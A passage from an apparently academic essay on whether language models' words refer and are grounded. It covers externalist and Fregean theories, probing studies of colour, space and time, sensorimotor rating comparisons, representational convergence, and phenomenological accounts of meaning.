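Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply from the internalist tradition, which explains meaning by what is in speakers' minds. They accept a version of the argument for names and perhaps for words like "water", but ask what object "democracy" or "love" could trace back to. Words such as "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a language model has no location that "here" could refer to. More generally, they hold that it is people, not words, who refer to things.

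Their point about "here" is good, and it limits what a model could inherit. Some of their other objections are weaker. They note that models process pieces of words, such as "motion" and "lessness" for "motionlessness", and that these pieces need not have histories of use. But a name keeps its history even when a printer sets it letter by letter. They also ask whether a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would have any philosophical significance. An externalist can answer that the model's words would refer to nothing, because the ants' trails have no history of use.

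Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call a model's statements false. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, the biography contains no errors, though readers may interpret its sentences in ways that make them false. They suggest that the characters a model plays, and not the model, might count as members of a linguistic community.

Putnam's own Twin Earth example shows the chief limitation of borrowed reference for the question of what a network learns. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different liquid, XYZ, which nobody can distinguish from water without chemistry. Even before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If engineers on both planets trained the same network in the same way on identical text, the two networks would have identical weights. On the externalist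 account, their word "water" would still refer to different liquids. So the structure of the weights would not be what makes "water" refer to water, and a much simpler program might borrow the reference just as well.

### Correspondences that do some work

Other theories give the internal structure a bigger role. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) starts from cells in a rat's brain that are each active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so the connections among the cells correspond to the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this correspondence to find a short route to a goal.

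Newman's objection rules out the idea that the correspondence is enough to make the cells represent places. The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires that the system exploit it, and Williams divides this into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing has to depend on the relations among the internal states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and we could match their shades to almost anything, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades.
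- **Success relevance:** the system has to do better at its task because the internal relations match the external ones. The distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among some asteroids, but the frog catches no more flies because of it.

As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues on questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the network added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the network was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it only moved the capital up the network's list of predictions, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the network compares "France" with "Paris" and then applies the same difference to "Poland".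 If so, its answers depend on a relation between vectors and not just on single vectors.

Success relevance is harder to establish, because we have to know what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków without much publicity. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to state facts about Poland, but succeed if its task were to predict what people usually write.

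Williams proposes an experiment to test which structure a network uses. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of its activations to match the real pairing of countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match how often the names occur together. The two probably differ for Australia, which writers may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. If the network relies on the real pairing, the adjustment towards that pairing should help the network more.

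The experiment would be worth doing, but it compares geography with a crude statistic. Most people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", so the statistic that models are trained to match is already consistent with real geography. To separate the facts from what people write in that exact context, researchers would need questions that most writers get wrong. Williams notes that a study of cities by Chen and colleagues came close to the right design, but it altered only the match with real geography and so had no other change to compare that with.

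### What training rewards

Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to determine its task. Frogs came to snap at small black moving things because those things were usually flies, which are food. So the frog's task is to catch food, and it fails when it catches a black pellet.

In next-token training, correctly predicting a false sentence that people often write counts as a success. When people rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, they tend to rate a false answer lower because it is false. Williams concludes that a model trained only to predict text has the task of producing probable text, while one trained further on ratings can have the task of giving true answers. He adds that a model trained only to predict text might still represent real capital cities to help it predict what people write about them.

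Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the same difference. In their view, most theories of how internal states come to be about things combine two ingredients. One is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. The other is a history of selection or learning that gives the state a function, so that the state, unlike smoke, can be mistaken. They argue that some language models, particularly those trained on human ratings, have both.

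The ratings, however, depend on what the raters believe. After the move to Kraków, a rater who had missed the news would still reward "Warsaw". A reasonable reply is that raters mostly believe "Warsaw" is right because Warsaw is the capital, so the fact helps to explain the reward, just as the food value of flies helps to explain the frog's behaviour. But the same reasoning applies to the training text, since people wrote "Warsaw" in millions of documents because Warsaw is the capital. If a fact can give a model's states their function through what raters approve, it is not obvious why it can't do so through what people write. The difference between the two kinds of training then looks smaller than Williams makes it.

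*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that Coelho Mollo and Millière allow some exceptions, accepting that a model can achieve grounding in limited domains without human ratings. The same paper raises the question of what grounding is worth if, as they insist, it doesn't show that a model understands anything. One answer is that grounding gives us a standard for calling an internal state mistaken, which we need whether or not the model understands anything.

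Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models satisfy five conditions drawn from different theories of mental representation. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

This is useful because it doesn't depend on one disputed theory, but the evidence comes from different networks. Much of the evidence for information and causal effects comes from Othello-GPT, while much of the evidence for structure comes from GPT-3's handling of directions and colours. A network that met one condition may not have a single state that meets all five.

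Othello-GPT is also an unusually easy case, because its training games weren't played on a physical board that it could represent. Rotating the board 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, so only the labels distinguish square A1 from H8 in the lists of moves. This doesn't matter, because for the purposes of the game an Othello board is only a set of squares in certain relations. Newman's objection has no force when the thing represented is only a structure, but it has plenty of force when the thing is a real place such as Poland.

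### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that none of these answers can succeed, for a simple reason:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. So what they produce has no literal meaning.

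Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. A woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about it, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. So her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada.

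The example shows that a speaker can intend one of several meanings that a community has already given a word. The claim that a word has no meaning unless someone makes that choice goes further than the example. "Coconut" is much less ambiguous, and when a user writes to a chatbot in English about fruit, the conversation may resolve any ambiguity that remains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that the conversation settles only how we interpret the reply.

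Their second premise depends on what counts as an intention, and they don't require a conscious plan. Sita's intention to talk about the animal can consist in her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, leading her to say "bat". They deny that a language model has even this kind of intention, partly because it encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment.

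That is true only of the stored embedding. In context, a network can have different activations for the two kinds of bat, as with "May" in Gemma. Researchers can use probes and interventions to test whether it does, and whether those activations lead it to write "bat". If a network passed these tests, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the activations were about bats. But the whole dispute would then be about grounding again, so the missing intention would no longer be an independent reason for doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires.

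Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about inferential role is stronger. They argue that even the rules for "and" give it a meaning only if the things it joins are already true or false. An electronic AND-gate outputs a high voltage when both its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. The gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if low voltage does, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. As with the male and female words, we can't tell from the pattern which reading is correct.

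They also imagine a language, English\*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* text with the same statistics as English text would have the same weights as a model trained on English, and would produce the same sentences. They use this example against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's output can derive its meaning from the training text, somewhat as a photocopy derives its meaning from the original book. But the statistics would stay the same only if the new meanings preserved the truth of what people write, as Putnam's rearrangements do. If "water" meant fire, for instance, people would write about cooking over water. The example therefore shows again, this time for language models, that patterns don't fix reference. It doesn't show that a model's words lack the meaning their history gives them, because speakers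 of English and of English\* would have given them different histories.

If the outputs are meaningless, why do people learn so much from them? Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by what they call ersatz meaning. When a chatbot says that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, choose the interpretation that makes it relevant and informative, and so form a true belief. We could do the same with the ants' trail. But nobody would rely on ants for information about bats, and the explanation leaves out why a model's sentences are so often true when we interpret them as English. That success depends on what the network learned from people writing about bats.

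### Sense without reference

Frege's distinction between sense and reference suggests a more modest position. He allowed that an expression can have a sense but no reference. "The least rapidly convergent series" is intelligible, but no such series exists, because for every convergent series there is another that converges more slowly.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, proposes that a network's vectors are something like Frege's senses. Frege thought of senses as public, unlike the private images in people's minds, and anyone with access to a network can inspect its vectors. Word vectors contribute to sentence vectors, as the senses of words contribute to the senses of sentences. A word can also have a vector, as it can have a sense, even if it refers to nothing in the world.

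Schüle leaves reference in doubt and suggests that a language model treats every word as if it occurred in indirect speech. Frege held that in "Ann believes that the morning star is a planet", the phrase "the morning star" refers to its usual sense rather than to Venus.

The comparison works for much of what people know when they know a word, but Frege also expected sense to determine reference, so that two expressions with the same sense could not refer to different things. If externalists are right, vectors don't meet this requirement, because the networks on Earth and Twin Earth would have the same vector for "water" even though the word referred to different substances. Putnam drew the same conclusion about people, whose thoughts about water would also have matched across the two planets before anyone discovered its chemistry. In this respect a network is no worse off than a speaker,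 provided it has its own connection with water or can borrow one.

Schüle also believes that training on human ratings leaves a model's semantic abilities largely unchanged, because it changes the internal representation very little. Coelho Mollo and Millière give such training a central place in their account. Both views could be right if sense depends on how the vectors are arranged and reference depends on their history, because a small change to the weights can give an existing internal state a new function.

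Frege compared reference to the moon, and sense to the image of the moon inside a telescope, which any number of observers can look at. It is an image of the moon because light from the moon formed it. If someone who had never seen or heard of the moon painted the same pattern on a slide, the slide would not be an image of the moon.

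## Does training on text arrive at the structure of perceived things?

Orange looks more like red than like blue. If a network trained only on text gives "orange" a vector closer to that of "red" than to that of "blue", it must have learned this relation from what people write. Colours make a good test because scientists have measured how different they look to people, so researchers can compare the vectors with data that don't come from text.

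### Colour words and colour chips

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how language models represent colour words with where those words fall in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. Its axes run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. Using records of 51 English speakers naming 330 coloured chips, they placed each colour word at the average position of the chips that people called by that name. To get the models' representation of each word, they averaged the activations of BERT and two similar models over sentences such as "the skirt is red", changing only the colour word.

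The 18 most common colour words make 153 pairs. The researchers compared these pairs two at a time using Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons where the network and CIELAB agree on which pair is more alike, minus the share where they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences, which means agreement about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Shuffling the colours removed the effect. But fastText, an older program with one fixed vector per word, scored 0.23, and the best table of PMI values scored 0.17.

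The correspondence is real but loose, and simple word vectors already showed most of it. It came mainly from broad groups of colours. "Violet" was close to "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", but the order within the groups was not consistently right. Larger models fitted better than smaller ones, and warm colours better than cool ones. Words that often occur in set phrases fitted worse, which makes sense, since "red tape" contains no information about how red looks.

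Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the colours. Its selectivity, the score on real colours minus the score on shuffled ones, was 0.76 for BERT and between 0.70 and 0.72 for the simpler methods. These scores are much less impressive than they look, because each chip was represented by the average of the vectors for the names people gave it. If the 18 word vectors point in sufficiently different directions, a linear map can send each word to its own colour however the words are arranged, and a chip that half the people call blue and half call green will land in between. Random vectors for the 18 words might therefore do nearly as well. A better test would be to fit the map without any chip that anyone called orange, then check where it puts "orange".

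More recent work reports closer matches. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* finds that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colours go with concepts correlate strongly with people's. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so this result can't show how much of the match came from text.

### Learning south from north

A network could represent the relations among directions correctly but have nothing connecting them to up and down on a map. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could supply the connection. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with the 1's position, such as "northeast" for the top right. After examples of north, east and northeast, the model had to name positions in the south and west. For colours, the prompt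 paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers from 0 to 255 that specify a colour on a screen. The examples came mostly from one region, such as the reds, and the questions from another.

The web is full of tables of RGB codes, so a model might simply have memorised the answers. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. In one version every compass direction moved by 90 degrees, so that the examples gave the wrong name to each position but kept the relations among the names. In a third condition they assigned the names at random. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right, in per cent, for words that were not among the examples:

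| | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 |

The GPT-2 models, which are far smaller, scored between 6 and 14 per cent even in the original worlds.

*Representation in large language models* takes the rotated colours as evidence against a look-up table, which seems right, because a memorised table would give wrong answers for rotated colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and suggest that the arrangement of a model's colour words may be nearly the same as that of the RGB codes. An accuracy of 23 per cent is weak support for this, especially since the scoring accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". Near misses help the case a little. GPT-3's answers were on average 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random, so they were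 often in the right region.

The rotated worlds also illustrate that the pattern of relations among direction words doesn't determine which direction each word names. What GPT-3 had learned from text helped it find south, but only after the examples had shown it which way was north in each world. The grids and codes were strings of digits, so the examples connected words with more text rather than with anything a person sees. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a photograph would be much harder to write out in this way.

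*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) distinguishes finding such a structure from being able to use it. It asks a model for the coordinates of objects described by compass directions, first with the usual axes and then with swapped or rotated ones. It also checks separately whether the model can state the new directions. A model that states them correctly but misplaces the objects can describe the altered space but can't reason in it.

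### A map in the activations

Patel and Pavlick relied on what models wrote. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked at activations instead. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method for places in the United States and New York, and to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when newspaper headlines were published.

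In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the positions of new places around the world and 86 per cent within the United States, but only 36 per cent within New York. For dates, it accounted for 84 per cent of the variation for historical figures, 89 per cent for songs, films and books, and 75 per cent for headlines. Non-linear probes did hardly any better.

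A probe could score well at locating places on a world map even if the network contained no map. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. The probe could learn where the middle of each country is and put Lyon, Brest and Lille all in the middle of France. Most countries are small compared with the world, so it would still score well, but the locations would come from the probe's training examples rather than from the network.

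Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location. A perfect score is 0, and guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error for a country's places rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when that country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong point. For a missing borough of New York, the error was 0.43, not much better than guessing.

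They call this weak evidence that the network itself represents position, and note that it might instead represent a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders. But even a set of overlapping regions is a crude map if it is fine enough to put a missing country roughly where it belongs.

They also showed that the model uses its representation of time. The activity of one unit in the smallest Llama-2 model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed that unit at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in sentences such as "[title] by [author] was written in 19". They compared the unit with nine others from the same layer but tried only three works, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement.

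*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data, with 29,503 works and 17,381 American places. An ordinary probe finds one direction along which the year increases. The new method finds any smooth functions of the year that the activations predict, so it can recover a curve that bends through several dimensions. This extends Gurnee and Tegmark's result, since a straight line through the activations captures only part of such a curve. It is also consistent with the rippled curve that Karkada and colleagues derived for years from word counts alone. They found maps of the American states from word counts too, so a map in Llama-2 shows that English text preserves a good deal of geography, but not that a transformer is needed to extract it.

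### Flowers, noses and feet

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers more of what people perceive than positions, dates and colours, which are easy to write as numbers. It compared how people and four language models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. One asked how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine a thing is. The other asked how much people experience it through each of six senses (including the sense of what is happening inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hand or the foot. The models received nearly the same instructions as the people.

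People don't agree perfectly about these things, so the fair question is whether a model agrees with a person as well as another person does. The table shows on how many scales the researchers found no evidence that it agreed less well:

| Model | Training data | Not tied to a sense or action (7 scales) | Senses (6) | Bodily action (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
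| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained only on text did not reach the human level on any of the eleven scales for senses and actions. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5's average ratings correlated with people's at above 0.90 for how good or bad a thing is, but at only 0.38 for how much people experience it with their feet and legs, and at 0.27 for how much they see it.

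The researchers also compared the arrangement of words within each group of scales. OpenAI's models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on the other scales, and much less well on bodily action. Google's models matched people much less well on both the senses and bodily action than on the other scales, with no significant difference between the two. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movements than about sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

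The questions measure only how strongly people associate a thing with a sense. "How much do you experience a flower by smelling?", for example, does not test whether someone knows what flowers smell like. Someone with no sense of smell could learn the right answer from other people, and text certainly mentions that roses are fragrant. So a low correlation may partly mean that a model handles an unfamiliar rating scale badly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models further on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' own ratings. This training included no smells, so the improvement suggests either that the models already had some of the information or that they can learn a lot from a few ratings. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) examines this kind of training directly.

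Researchers can also avoid this difficulty by estimating the ratings from the network's vectors instead of asking the model for them. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) fits a projection from the stored vectors of more than 34,000 words to the eleven sense and action scales, and checks its predictions in experiments with nearly 300 people. If the projection can predict ratings for words it was not fitted to, the vectors contain sensory information, whether or not the model gives accurate ratings when asked.

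The gap extends to abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models anchor their meaning differently from people. In the 2023 version of their study, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the scales for senses and actions than on the others, for both abstract and concrete words. Across all the scales, GPT-4's median correlation with people's ratings was 0.56 for abstract words and 0.65 for concrete ones, though the 2025 version found no clear overall effect of concreteness.

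None of this shows that text-only models lack the meanings of the words. Xu and colleagues mention research in which people born blind understood colours similarly to sighted people. Where blind and sighted people do differ, we don't usually say they mean different things by "flower". The ratings measure how closely a model's associations match those of people with the usual senses.

### Do pictures close the gap?

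GPT-4, which had learned from images, did much better than GPT-3.5. To test whether the images were responsible, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings on each scale follow their ratings for sight. GPT-4 improved most on scales that follow sight closely, such as how easy a thing is to imagine, as expected if images help. A scale's connection with sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and for 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini.

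This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much besides images, and OpenAI has published few details. In the 2023 figures, GPT-3.5 also did unusually badly on the two scales closest to sight, with correlations of 0.27 for sight and 0.26 for ease of imagining. GPT-4 reached 0.76 and 0.91, but any better model had more room to improve on these scales than on one where GPT-3.5 was already above 0.90. Training on images also doesn't guarantee human-level results, since Gemini learned from images and still failed to reach the human level on all six senses.

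Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared 30 models' vectors and their answers to more than 1,700 questions about the senses. Models trained on images did no better than models trained on text alone. The models did significantly worse on sight than on the other senses and struggled with questions about space. This is stronger evidence about images than a comparison of two pairs of commercial models, though it concerns a different ability. A model may need to reason about positions to answer a question about sight, but not to say that people experience a rainbow mainly by seeing it.

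On present evidence, training on images can make a model's associations more like people's without making it better at answering questions about what people perceive. To settle the question, researchers would need to train two large models that differ only in whether they are trained on images, then test both models' associations and their answers to questions about perception, which nobody has yet done.

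In a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, propose adding models trained on sounds or smells to find out which senses contribute to human concepts. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. For smell, it may contain quite a lot. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a study by Kumar and colleagues, who found that people tend to describe chemically similar molecules in similar ways, using words such as "citrus" or "woody". A program could predict the descriptions from chemistry with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's words for smells therefore preserve some of the structure of what they smell, and a network could in principle learn that part from text.

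### Matching words with pictures

If text and images both preserve the structure of things, networks trained separately on each should end up with similar arrangements. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that language models and vision models seem to converge as they get larger. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave the name Platonic Representation Hypothesis to the general claim that capable networks of all kinds are approaching a single representation of the world.

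The most striking evidence comes from matching without a dictionary. Suppose a language model gives "cat" and "dog" a similarity of 0.8, "dog" and "truck" 0.3, and "cat" and "truck" 0.1. A vision model has sorted photographs into three unlabelled piles, with similarities of 0.7 between B and C, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.2 between A and B. B and C must be the animals, so A is the trucks. C is closer to the trucks than B is, so C is the dogs. In general, we look for the assignment π of words to piles that maximises

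Σ W(i, j) × V(π(i), π(j))

where W contains the similarities between words and V those between piles. The right assignment here scores 0.70, and exchanging cats with dogs lowers it to 0.66.

Ten categories have 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues checked every assignment and correctly matched as many as 100 per cent of the categories. Schnaus and colleagues also used a faster method to build a classifier that received no labelled pictures. It was right 51.1 per cent of the time on a standard set of ten categories, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

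A small set of known concepts also helps in matching words to images. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of word learning in which a program had to pair two new words with two new images by comparing them with concepts it already had. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A pattern of words could be matched to anything, but in these results the correct match between words and photographs was the best fit surprisingly often. The researchers had already narrowed the candidates by choosing only ten categories, all covered by both models. Matching all the words in English to everything anyone could photograph would involve far more possible assignments and far more near ties.

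Text models can also be matched with one another. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the embeddings of different text models without showing it any text embedded by both. They trained it to produce vectors that were hard to distinguish from the second model's own, and to return a vector to where it started when translating it there and back. The translator's success is good evidence that the arrangement of embeddings doesn't depend on the details of one network. But the models learned from similar text, so the match between them is weaker evidence about perceived things than a match between words and photographs.

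Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for the scale of the models and found that some of the claimed convergence was weaker than it had appeared. Correlations between models and brains are also small. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp include in their evidence, similarities between words in a language model correlated at about 0.086 with similarities in listeners' brain activity, compared with about 0.057 for fixed word vectors.

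Ramidi and Scharp think that a common structure survives these doubts, but they deny that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the methods engineers use to make embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. The second possibility is hard to exclude for text and photographs, because people wrote the text and chose what to photograph, usually things they have words for. If cats and dogs are close together in both text and image embeddings, this may be because people treat them alike. To separate the influence of people from the structure of the things themselves, we would need images that nobody chose, such as pictures taken every minute by a camera attached to an animal.

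### Why two learners might draw the same lines

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a blog post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, offers a mathematical reason why separate minds might settle on the same meanings. They treat a mind as a set of probabilities about the world, revised as evidence comes in. When Carol says that the fox jumped, Alice and Bob each revise something in their own model of the world. For communication to work, what Alice revises must be roughly equivalent to what Bob revises, although nobody can compare the two directly.

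The argument starts from the observation that children can learn a word from a few examples. If a word could stand for any yes-or-no property of what a child sees, the child would need a labelled example of every possible picture, because each example settles the answer for only one. Three black-or-white dots can form 8 pictures, which have 2⁸, or 256, possible properties, so the child would need all 8 examples. With a million dots, the child would need far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Children must therefore have only a small set of candidate meanings before they hear the word.

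Wentworth and Lorell propose, as a first simplified model, that the candidates are clusters of similar things. Alice and Bob have each sorted flowers into kinds by their measurements, and a word then needs only about one example to attach it to a kind. Their kinds will be equivalent under three conditions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the measurements of the next flower.
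- **Mediation:** within a kind, one measurement gives no information about another.
- **Redundancy:** the kind is still clear if we ignore any one measurement.

Suppose there are only two measurements, petals and sepals, and Alice can tell her kinds apart by either one alone. If one of Bob's kinds contained flowers from two of hers, then within that kind a flower's petals would show which of Alice's kinds it belonged to, and so would give information about its sepals. But mediation means that petals give no information about sepals within any of Bob's kinds. So each of Bob's kinds falls inside one of Alice's, and by the same argument each of hers falls inside one of his.

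They tried this on a well-known set of about 150 irises with four measurements each, running the same sorting program twice from different starting points. Each run's labels carried 1.57 bits of information. Once we know a flower's label in one run, only 0.22 bits of uncertainty remain about its label in the other. The theoretical upper limits were 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other.

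This is a very easy test, because both runs used the same program and the same flowers, and mediation held exactly only because it was built into the program. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge larger gaps. They can't yet say what happens when Alice and Bob agree only approximately about the next flower, and they don't think clusters are rich enough for the meanings of most everyday words. Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same features before they start. To avoid assuming that they agree on features such as petals, Wentworth suggests that different minds will at least agree about which things are near each other in space and time.

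That assumption is reasonable for two people in a garden, but a network trained on text predicts the next word, and the features in its data are words at positions in a sentence rather than events at places and times. So the proof doesn't cover a person and a language model, or a language model and a vision model. To extend it, someone would have to show that the kinds people find in the world also account for the words in text. This is plausible for roses, which people can recognise by sight, touch or smell and which turn up in sentences about gardens, weddings and thorns. It is less plausible for the way the foot moves in walking, which people rarely describe.

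## What structure do phenomenologists find in meaning, and do they grant it to networks?

Most people can walk without being able to say how they move their feet. Phenomenologists are particularly interested in such abilities because much of experience depends on things nobody puts into words. They have found much structure in this unspoken part of experience, but disagree about whether a network trained on text could have any of it.

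The German philosopher Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology around 1900. His method begins by setting aside the question of whether the things we experience exist outside us. Someone who thinks the phone rang can describe the sound, where it seemed to come from and what they expected next, without first checking whether it rang. Phenomenologists don't doubt that phones exist, but they want to describe how things appear without relying on a theory of what causes the appearance.

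### Acts, objects and senses

Husserl distinguished a mental act, such as judging or wishing, from its content and its object. In one of his examples, one person asserts that there are intelligent beings on Mars, another asks whether there are, and a third wishes there were. The acts differ but have the same content, much as different attitudes can share a proposition in Chalmers's account.

Acts can also have the same object but different contents. "The victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" both pick out Napoleon, but someone could think of him as one without knowing that he was also the other. This is close to Frege's distinction between sense and reference. Husserl later used *noema* for the object of an act just as the act presents it. He wrote that the sense of our perception of an apple tree in the garden cannot burn down, although the tree itself can.

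In 1969 Dagfinn Føllesdal argued that a noema is a Fregean sense, generalised from language to every kind of mental act, including perception. On this reading, when we see a tree, the noema is an abstract entity that directs us at the tree, and we never see the noema itself. Others, including Robert Sokolowski, hold that the noema is just the tree, considered as it appears to us. If Føllesdal is right, we can ask whether a network's vectors function as noemata, as Schüle asked whether they function as Fregean senses. Sokolowski's reading leaves no intermediate entity for a vector to resemble.

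### Keys, houses and melodies

Someone in the kitchen who says "My keys are in the bedroom drawer" means the keys without seeing them. Husserl called this an empty intention. Seeing the keys in the drawer fulfils it, and finding no keys there disappoints it. Fulfilment requires the person to recognise what they see as the same thing they meant. Much of language consists of empty intentions, since people mostly talk about things that aren't in front of them.

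Perception is partly empty too. Someone who looks at the front of a house sees a house, and takes it to have a back, rooms inside and a street outside. These anticipated aspects are the horizon of the experience. A horizon leaves details open but sets limits, so a back wall of an unusual colour would be a mild surprise, while finding no back at all, as on a film set, would be a much greater one.

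Our experience of time has a similar structure. Nobody could hear a melody if each note vanished from experience before the next one began. Husserl used "retention" for our continuing awareness of the note that has just ended, and "protention" for our openness to what is about to come. Neither is a separate act of remembering or predicting. For example, a listener notices when an unfamiliar tune stops one note early, without having predicted how it would end.

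Husserl also distinguished between parts that can exist on their own and parts that can't. A table leg can exist without the table, but the colour of the table top can't exist without a surface. He applied this distinction to meanings. "Or" has a dependent meaning, which needs other meanings of the right kinds to complete it. "A round or" is therefore nonsense, whereas "a round square" has a meaning, although no object could be both round and square.

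### Hammers and canes

Martin Heidegger, who had been Husserl's assistant, started from how people use things. In *Being and Time* (1927), a hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening things together, and fastening is for making a shelter where people can live protected from bad weather. A carpenter attends to the boards and usually notices the hammer only when something goes wrong with it. For Heidegger, a thing is a hammer only through its place in this network of involvements.

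Saussure similarly thought that a word gets its value from its place among other words, but the relations he had in mind were contrasts, such as the one between "hammer" and "mallet". A hammer itself is related to other things by its purpose, such as building a shelter, and the chain of purposes ends with people who care about staying dry.

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the body a central role. A blind man with a new cane feels pressure on his palm and may have to work out where the kerb is. Once he is used to the cane, he feels the kerb at its tip. Merleau-Ponty thought the habit eliminates the inference rather than just speeding it up. The walks on which the man learned to use the cane have together changed how the street feels to him, even if he remembers none of them. Merleau-Ponty called this sedimentation. He also described how people seek the best grip on what they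 perceive, as when a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting to see it properly.

### Dreyfus and the millions of facts

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used these ideas against the artificial intelligence of his day, whose programmers wrote down facts and rules as symbols. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believed that a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a situation. If programmers add rules for choosing the relevant facts, the computer needs more rules for when to apply those, and so on. People escape this regress, he thought, because they already see a situation as one that calls for a hammer, for example. He also thought that learning their way around a city changes how it looks to people, and that they rely on this rather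 than on an internal map.

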